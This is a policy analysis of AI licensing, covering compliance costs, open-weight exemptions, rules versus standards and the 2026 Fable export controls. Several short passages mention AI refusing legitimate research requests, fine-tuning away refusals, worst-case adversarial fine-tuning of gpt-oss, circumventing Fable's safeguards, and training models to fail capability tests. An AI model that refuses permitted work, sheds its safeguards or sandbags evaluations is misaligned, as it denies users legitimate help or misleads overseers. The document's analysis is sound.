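Few companies can raise this much money. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front. Developers can rent computing power instead, but data centre owners want long commitments, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November it planned to sell new shares worth $56 billion to $63 billion, at the prices given in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

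### Estimates of compliance costs

The published estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers cover testing, documentation and reporting. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. These were the most demanding rules then under negotiation, and they did not become law in that form. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured strict rules, assumed that a developer would assign five extra staff to testing for at least three months, hire outside evaluators, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system.

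The total compliance cost was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The larger model needed 33 times the investment to build, so compliance fell from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%. This is consistent with the first premise of the objection to licensing, but even 1.34% is a small share.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society used the full price of buying the chips, which put GPT-4 at €457 million. Poleg's chart spreads the cost of the chips over their working life, which implies a cost in the tens of millions. A developer training a small model on rented chips would pay even less. If chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, 10^24 operations cost about $2.2 million. Compliance would then add more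 than a third to the cost of the training run, though much less to a budget that also includes researchers' salaries.

The American estimates are rougher. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models send it quarterly reports. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 were covered. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups replied that this estimate was much too low, as Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

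Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140, which suggests the method isn't very reliable. In a later article for AEI, Rinehart used the same method and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart quotes, 2,810 hours would cost only $1.1 million.

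Critics of regulation often use a much larger figure for Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by Laurer and colleagues that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and an estimate by Koh and colleagues that puts the cost at up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is for frontier models. Applying the 17% to OpenAI's 2025 research budget would imply compliance costs of more than $3 billion, a figure no one has proposed.

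### A worked example

A licence would probably require more than these rules do, so suppose it costs a developer $10 million a year for three years. Suppose also that investors want a 10% annual return, and that all of the developer's spending is tied up while a finished model waits for approval. The table also shows the cost of a 7.2-month wait, the extra delay that Stern found for pioneering medical devices.

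| Development spending over three years | Compliance as a share of spending | Capital cost of a 30-day wait | Capital cost of a 7.2-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.3% | $82 million | $600 million |
| $1 billion | 3% | $8 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 60% | $0.4 million | $3 million |

For the largest developer, one 30-day wait costs nearly three times as much as three years of paperwork. The two costs are equal for a developer that spends about $3.7 billion, and the paperwork costs more for developers that spend less. But if approval took 7.2 months, the wait would cost the developer that spends $1 billion twice as much as the paperwork.

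In this example, a delay costs every developer the same share of its spending, so it gives large developers no advantage. In practice, newcomers would probably do worse. Investors want a higher return from a risky startup, and if they want 25% a year, a 30-day wait would cost the $1 billion developer about $21 million. An established developer can also keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

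Models also lose value quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in cyber capability. If a developer waited that long for a licence, its customers could be able to download an equally good model for free. But the example overstates how much capital sits idle, because a developer can use the same chips to train its next model while the regulator considers the last one.

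American developers may already face something similar. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. If the paper is right, a newcomer would struggle to predict how long it would wait for approval, because it can't read the terms.

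### Why a licence might add little

The argument that a licence hardly matters rests on how much leading AI companies already spend. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 came to $10 million roughly every two and a quarter hours. A company that can't raise another $10 million a year for a licence can't compete with it anyway. Firms for which $10 million would be a serious burden are far below the threshold and would not need a licence, so the cost falls only on companies that can easily afford it.

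This argument is strong for the leaders and for very small firms, but weaker for firms in between, because a company decides whether to enter a market by comparing the cost with its expected profit. If a developer expects to make $50 million on $1 billion of spending, a $30 million compliance bill takes 60% of the profit, even though it is only 3% of the spending. In the Cournot example, even a $5 licence removed a firm that was just breaking even. Few firms are likely to be in this position because natural barriers are high, but with only five leading developers, one more would matter a good deal.

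### Replies to this argument

Kapoor and Narayanan made the first reply in 2023, pointing out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Denain and Wu describe one way this helps newcomers. A leader uses most of its computing power to find out what works, and a follower can skip much of that expense by learning the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own models. MiniMax's high share of spending on final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

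Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected more companies to reach the frontier if developers improved models by means other than ever larger training runs, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This weakens the claim that money alone keeps newcomers out. A licence wouldn't necessarily stop them, because a developer that needs less training computation can stay under a compute threshold. But it could hold newcomers back if officials added a capability test, as King suggests, because efficient developers with small budgets would then need a licence too.

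The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of a strong, low-cost entrant. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in rented computing power. That figure leaves out research and earlier experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would need to spend. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax are a better guide, and show that each spent a few per cent of what OpenAI did on computing for research. By October 2026, Epoch AI ranked a Z.ai model as the best open-weight model for cyber capability.

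At those rates, Z.ai would spend about $650 million on research computing over three years and MiniMax about $420 million. A $30 million compliance bill would be 5% of Z.ai's total and 7% of MiniMax's, which is noticeable but probably not enough to put either company out of business. Neither would have had to pay it if the threshold were 10^26 operations, because each company's final runs in the table above seem to add up to only a little more than 10^25. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of 10^26. So low-cost entrants are good evidence that a developer can compete without tens of billions of dollars, but a high threshold would have exempted most of them.

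The level of the threshold therefore matters, as does whether it changes. On the rental assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million, or anywhere from $120 million to $560 million across Denain and Wu's ranges. A run of 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act and in Anthropic's leaked draft, costs about $22 million. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would therefore bring in companies about a tenth of the size, and the same compliance bill would be about ten times as large relative to their size.

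Leaving a threshold alone has the same effect more slowly. If the price of computing halved twice, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. Epoch AI projects that developers will have built tens to hundreds of models above that amount of compute by 2030. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to Trahan's office, but would not require them to. If the compute threshold became outdated, the dollar thresholds would still protect small companies from the audit and the verifier, so this reply is much stronger against a licence that relies on compute alone.

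Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, instead suggests measuring a model's autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems, so that the scale shifts as those systems improve. This would help newcomers, but a model a year behind the leaders may still be dangerous.

Developers who modify other people's models are a harder case. Like the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count the computing power used in both the original training and later fine-tuning (FPF, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The first version of the RAISE Act also covered some smaller models derived from large ones (FPF, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would treat a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing frontier model by further training or by adding tools.

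A company might spend $2 million adapting an open-weight model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it then needed a licence at $10 million a year, each year of the licence would cost five times as much as the adaptation. The two state laws mostly avoid this problem because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A licensing law without such a limit could hurt companies that adapt models more than those that train them from scratch.

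Investors might also avoid a company because it is approaching the threshold. The law firm BurgherGray, in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), warns that the Act's duties could deter innovation at early-stage companies. That seems unlikely under the amended law, since few early-stage companies have $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also notes that penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in 2026, after both states had passed their laws, according to 财联社. But that may not show how a licence would affect investment in new companies, because OpenAI is an incumbent and neither law lets an official refuse permission.

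The possibility of refusal could matter much more to investors than the cost of complying. Suppose they expect a new developer to be worth $1.5 billion if it can release its model and nothing if it can't. A 10% chance of refusal would lower its expected value by $150 million, five times the cost of three years' paperwork. An established developer would lose less if refused, because it would still have revenue from its older models. These numbers are invented, and there is no good evidence yet on how investors would react to an AI licence. Still, the studies of Europe's privacy law found fewer new apps after it took effect, even though developers didn't need approval to release them, so it would be surprising if a licence had no such effect.

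### Which developers are at the margin?

If a developer spends $225 million on a final run, and final runs take between 10% and 23% of its research computing, its research computing budget is between $1 billion and $2.3 billion. A company crossing a threshold of 10^26 operations for the first time would have a budget of roughly this size. Such a budget is also close to the point at which the FRONTIER Act's audit would begin to apply, if the company had enough revenue.

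Several young companies have raised this much. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, and the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September. Companies like these could afford $10 million a year. They would be much more vulnerable to a wait of six months or more, particularly if they had little revenue from older models. They would also be more vulnerable to investors' doubts about whether a regulator would approve an unfamiliar approach.

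With a threshold of 10^25, a developer just large enough to need a licence would have a research computing budget of roughly $100 million to $230 million, similar to that of Z.ai or MiniMax in 2025. Many more companies and some publicly funded projects could raise that much, and the paperwork alone might deter a few of them. With no minimum size, as in the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, the licence could determine whether firms that spend $50 million or less enter the market. These firms face low natural barriers to building a specialised model, and compliance could cost more than half their budget.

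## Can open-source and academic developers be exempted?

Most academics and open-source projects would not need an exemption from a licence with a high compute threshold, because they never train anything that large. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $225 million, more than almost any university could spend on one experiment. The difficult case is a developer that trains a frontier model and wants to publish the weights. Exempting that developer would leave out some of the models that most need checking, but applying the usual licence conditions may make publication impossible.

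### Why published weights are harder to license

A company that serves a model from its own computers can promise a regulator to watch for misuse, block abusive customers, fix flaws and shut the model down if necessary, but a developer that publishes the weights can't keep these promises. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones: more people can get open models, users can modify them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither take them back nor see what people do with them.

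Users can fine-tune a published model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They can also do this by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has to install a corrected version, and that criminals have good reason to keep the old one. A regulator would therefore have only one chance, before publication, to judge the model and the versions other people might make of it.

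Some open-weight developers accept that open models call for more caution before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing set of safety practices to open models. It was a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Many of the existing practices were designed for developers who could limit access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Tse and colleagues concluded that tests of an open model should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of capability, because few safeguards are available after release. Z.ai's agreement is more persuasive because it has a commercial interest in open weights, although the framework is voluntary.

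Some control over open models remains after release, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest ones. Many people instead use hosting companies such as Together AI or Amazon, which know what they are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to monitor use. A government could also license the hosts, much as Microsoft proposed for data centres in 2023. Licensing hosts would not cover a well-funded group with its own servers, the kind of attacker that Tse and colleagues think could make most use of the largest open models.

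### Four kinds of exemption

Lawmakers can base an exemption on why a developer built a model, how it releases the model, how big the developer is, or what the model can do.

An exemption for research is harder to justify than it sounds, because research models don't always stay in the laboratory. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. An unscrupulous company could also train a model "for research" without a licence and later sell it. The exemption therefore has to end when the model is released, and it should probably depend on good security before then.

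An exemption for open weights would help the projects that critics of licensing most want to protect. But a developer facing a seven-month wait for approval could also avoid it by publishing the weights, and still earn money by selling a hosted version. The exemption would therefore encourage developers to publish weights, which is the only kind of release that can't be undone.

Size is easier to check, because accountants already measure revenue. But a biology startup with twenty employees could fine-tune a published frontier model on data about viruses and stay far below any revenue limit. A large company might also fund a nominally separate startup to do its riskiest training. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by combining the revenue and spending of affiliates. However, affiliates must be under some form of common control, so a minority investment would probably not count.

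Exempting models that lack dangerous capabilities best matches the purpose of a safety law. However, somebody has to test for those capabilities, and a developer that wants the exemption has little reason to test thoroughly. Tests of an open model also have to cover modified versions, as Seger and colleagues recommend, so its developer might pay more to prove that it is exempt than the developer of a hosted model would. A compute threshold is a cheaper substitute, but a developer can avoid it through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs.

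### What the laws exempt

None of these three laws and bills would require a developer to get a licence, but they show how legislators have handled the same problem.

| Ground for exemption | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Models built and used only for scientific research | None | None |
| Open weights | Some paperwork, except for models with systemic risk | None | None |
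| Size of developer | None for general-purpose models | Main duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Audit starts above $50 million in revenue and at $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Compute | Extra duties generally start above 10^25 operations | Duties start above 10^26 | Duties start above 10^26 |

The EU's research exemption covers models whose sole purpose is scientific research, whether a company or a university develops them. It ends if the developer puts the model on the market. But a developer that used a powerful model only for AI research inside its own laboratory might argue that it was exempt, even though Anderljung and colleagues gave internal use as one reason for licensing development.

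Under the EU's open-source exemption, a developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 times that amount, while DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of it.

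The European Commission narrowed the exemption further in guidance in July 2025. A licence does not count as open source if it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very large numbers of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 restricts such companies, so that model would fail on two grounds. The exemption seems a sensible compromise, because it reduces the paperwork for ordinary open models but does not release the most powerful ones from safety duties.

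SB 53 bases its duties on size. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year still has to publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a separate exemption for accredited universities doing academic research. If a university transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company would take on the legal duties, so it couldn't avoid them by paying a university to train its models.

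The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or open weights. Its revenue test would do little to exempt a large university, because it counts gross revenue from any source, presumably including tuition and hospital fees. The university would avoid the audit only because it spends far less than $1 billion on AI. How the revenue test would apply to a nonprofit is less clear, since the bill doesn't define revenue and a nonprofit may rely on donations.

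Under the bill, releasing weights would require a new public report only if the release counted as a "substantial modification", meaning that it made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for deciding when a new assessment is necessary. For the very largest developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra outside assessment.

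### How much risk do open weights add?

Whether open-weight developers deserve gentler rules depends partly on how much harm their models make possible. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the misuse a model enables beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises roughly as follows:

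1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the extra risk from publishing the weights.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, suppose an open model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If a textbook explains it equally well, the marginal risk is close to zero. The risk is higher if the model can also work out why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't do. It falls again if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders well enough to stop an attacker.

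Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not measured marginal risk properly. The paper's 25 authors included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had opposed licensing in 2023, and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but its criticism of the earlier studies was fair.

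Seger and colleagues were more worried about models that did not exist yet. They thought publishing software code usually helps defenders more than attackers, but that publishing highly capable AI might not, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't easily fix the flaws. They concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", and listed licensing among the ways a government could prevent their release.

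The two papers disagree less about how risky open models are than about who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, and Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models improved. But Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks rigorously before publishing a highly capable model, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked people who warn of a danger to show that open models make it worse.

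OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with three Chinese open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much.

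This is far better evidence than a test of the unmodified model would have been. But for the comparison with o3, OpenAI used a version that doesn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards stop most attackers in practice, publishing an equally capable open model would add more risk than the comparison suggests.

The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the risk from the models already available. After ten releases the risk would be 63% higher, although every developer could truthfully say its own model added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that small increases in risk add up, and it estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

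On one OpenAI test of practical knowledge for biological work, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The top models were within five points of an estimate of expert performance. Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, so these scores don't show that an amateur could make a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

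The case for exempting every open model has weakened since 2024. If frontier models can do serious harm and open models are less than a year behind, the exemption would only delay that harm. But a country that restricts its own open models gains little if people can download equally dangerous ones from abroad, and in 2026 many of the best open models came from China.

### Competition from China

Chinese open models usually trail the best American systems but cost less (Fortune, 2026). In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already used Chinese open models widely, although much of that use was hard to track, and that no American open model could match them on price and performance. Users included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley,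 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Both committees want to reduce Chinese influence, so they had some reason to stress how far it had spread, but the named companies had briefed them on how they used the models.

Part of the price difference comes from openness itself. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. Critics of licensing say regulation would destroy this kind of competition. Licensing only American models would instead shift that business to Chinese developers.

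As of mid-October 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on its trade blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November, it was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without a new restriction (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

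The Manhattan Institute would rather give American developers an incentive to open their models. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would increase competition among companies that build on the models, but it would also let the biggest developers cooperate legally and decide how good the free versions are.

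### Do federal rules target open source?

Some critics think the threat to open source is deliberate. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, accuses large AI companies of pushing for federal regulation in order to limit open models. Wallstreetcn's *美国正一步步走向“封禁开源模型”？* summarises a more detailed version from the All-In podcast, which argues that big companies might persuade the government to write one safety standard into law for everyone. Open models would fail it because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them, so a rule that looked fair would gradually push them out. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that regulation could also have this effect by accident.

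The podcast's mechanism is plausible, and it wouldn't depend on what the companies intended. A licence that required every developer to monitor its users would effectively ban open weights. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't contain such a requirement. Its cybersecurity provision covers only "nonpublic model weights", which suggests that the drafters considered developers who publish their weights. The emergency order is a bigger problem for open developers, because they could obey it only by ending downloads.

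The claim about motive is weaker. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies defended open models in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed at that point (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). So the biggest AI companies are not united against open weights, at least in public. But signing a letter commits a company to little, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both cited security in arguing for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Many signatories also stood to gain from open models, because Nvidia sells chips across the industry and Meta and Mistral publish open models themselves.

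The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they're released, but it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and opposes "premature restrictions". It doesn't say what evidence would justify a restriction.

An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argued that government safety reviews should cover open models too, and that the government should ban any model that fails. It acknowledged the common objection that a ban would stop only honest users, since anyone abroad could still download the weights. That objection is strong once a developer has published a model, but much weaker before publication, when one company still holds the only copies and a regulator can tell it to wait.

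*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) proposes a middle way, in which each party's duties depend on what it knows and controls. A 2025 California law required operating system makers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux often have no accounts for their users, so they could not easily comply. Legislators revised a follow-up bill to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

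The same principle would apply fairly well to everyday misuse of AI. Hosts could monitor their customers, while the original developer would be accountable for its pre-release tests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. But the principle can't justify a complete exemption for frontier weights, because a developer has full control over a model until it publishes the weights, and chooses to give up that control.

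### What academics need

Academics seldom need permission to train a frontier model, but many need access to one. Some research on how models work and how their safeguards fail requires the weights. Closed models also hinder other research, because companies retire old versions, which prevents anyone from repeating experiments that used them, and safety filters can block legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who simulated human behaviour online, including abusive comments, which most closed models would have refused to write.

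A licence could therefore harm academics who would never have to apply for one. If it led companies to stop publishing model weights, researchers would have to rely on older models, foreign ones or whatever access a company chose to give them. Nobody has measured this effect, because no country has had such a licence for long enough. The harm would probably be small for research that can use older models and larger for research on new capabilities.

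Seger and colleagues suggest structured access, in which approved researchers and auditors can study a model closely but cannot copy it. This protects the weights, but the developer may favour friendly researchers or refuse access to critics. The FRONTIER Act would remove one small obstacle. Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it would not count as deploying it, so the developer would not have to publish a report first. This exception would not cover giving the model to a chemist who simply wanted to use it.

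Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders asked the government to withdraw the restriction, UNB reported. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but an article in Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust among users abroad and made open models more attractive.

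An exemption for universities that train models would not have helped a foreign doctoral student who lost access that day. Public funding for computing would help academics run open models, but not study closed ones. A House draft from June 2026 would have required AI companies to give maintainers of open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix security flaws (Cybersecurity Dive). A licensing law could also require large developers to give independent academics access, which would help most of them far more than an exemption from a training rule that would never apply to them.

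## Should a licence depend on fixed rules or on a regulator's judgement?

A developer without an exemption needs to know what it must prove to get a licence. A law can specify this in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or leave it to an official's judgement, like a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the ban a standard. In 2026 the US government intervened in the release of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI with hardly any published rules, which provides some evidence of what happens when AI developers depend on officials' judgement.

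### When a rule is worth writing

In a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference between the two is when officials work out what the law requires. They do this before anyone acts if they write a rule, and afterwards, case by case, if they use a standard. A rule takes more work to write, but then less work for officials to apply and for everyone else to understand. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

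For example, suppose a good test for dangerous capabilities costs $20 million to develop and $1 million to run on each model, while judging a model from scratch costs $3 million. The test is cheaper once officials have used it on more than ten models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the test would break even in about five months. But if it went out of date after three months and officials had to start again, judging each model from scratch would be cheaper.

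Kaplow also pointed out that people must spend money to learn what a law requires. Under a standard, a startup might pay lawyers to guess what the regulator will accept, while a developer whose staff meet the regulator every month can ask. Discretion can therefore be a fixed cost that falls mostly on newcomers, even if every official is honest.

### Three tests for an AI licence

An AI licensing law could set a compute threshold or a pass mark on a named evaluation, or it could require the developer's risk mitigation to be "adequate".

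| Test | Who can predict the result | How a developer could game it | How fast it dates | How an incumbent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Any developer, before training | Distil a stronger model, or use more computing power after training | Within a few years | Lobby for a lower number that catches smaller rivals |
| Pass mark on a named evaluation | Anyone who can run the test, after training | Train the model to do well on that test | Perhaps within months | Get a test adopted that its own models already pass |
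| "Adequate" mitigation | Mainly developers who know the regulator | Select flattering evidence and present it well | Slowly | Persuade officials that its own practices define "adequate" |

A compute threshold is the most predictable of these, but it can only determine who needs a licence. Two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different safeguards, so officials still need another test to decide which to approve.

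An evaluation measures danger more directly. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is especially suited to evaluation, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and a model either exploits it or fails to. However, a developer that wants its model to look harmless could train it to fail the test's questions, and a user might later restore that ability by fine-tuning. A regulator would need to run its own tests and keep changing the questions. It would also have to avoid adopting one company's test wholesale, because doing so could raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described.

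A law that requires "adequate" mitigation lets officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw when it was written. The FRONTIER Act's standard of "acceptable" mitigation would work this way. But such a standard also makes favouritism hard to detect. If an official approves one company's safeguards and rejects another's, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the safeguards really differed.

Companies can influence either kind of test. They lobby over a rule mostly while officials are writing it, and rivals can read and attack the resulting text, although a biased rule may last for years. They can lobby over a standard with every application, often in private. A newcomer may therefore suffer more from a badly written rule at first, but it can at least find out what the rule requires.

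### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that was supposed to create a voluntary review of powerful AI models before release. Several agencies would build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners.

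One section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials can claim to do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

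Fear of licensing had nearly stopped the order. In May, Trump called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, after a call from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could turn into a licence. The draft already contained the disclaimer, but it allowed 90 days for a review. If companies release six models every three months, officials would have an average of six models under review at any time with a 90-day review, and two with a 30-day review.

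Critics also doubted that the review would stay voluntary. Reddy (2026) points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned of a "bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

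In Kaplow's terms, a classified benchmark is a rule, because officials fix its content in advance, but a developer who isn't allowed to see it will find it no more predictable than a standard. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer could train a model to beat a published test. But the government could publish the topics and the pass mark and keep only the questions secret, as exam boards do.

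### Fable and GPT-5.6

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power when it sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer. Export law lets the department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

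The government did have reasons for the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, citing Reuters). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and gain abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the company was Amazon, and officials complained that Dario Amodei had not taken the problem seriously enough.

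Anthropic replied that Commerce had given no specific details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

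Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that Fable had in one case shown how a flaw could be abused, which is more worrying than finding it. Still, the two sides seem to have disagreed less about what the model did than about whether it mattered, given what other models could already do. An evaluation can't settle that question unless somebody has decided beforehand how much extra danger is too much. Even in cybersecurity, then, a good test would leave less to argue about but would not remove the need for judgement.

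On 26 June Commerce allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). By then Commerce's AI testing centre had tested a new safety filter for Fable 5.

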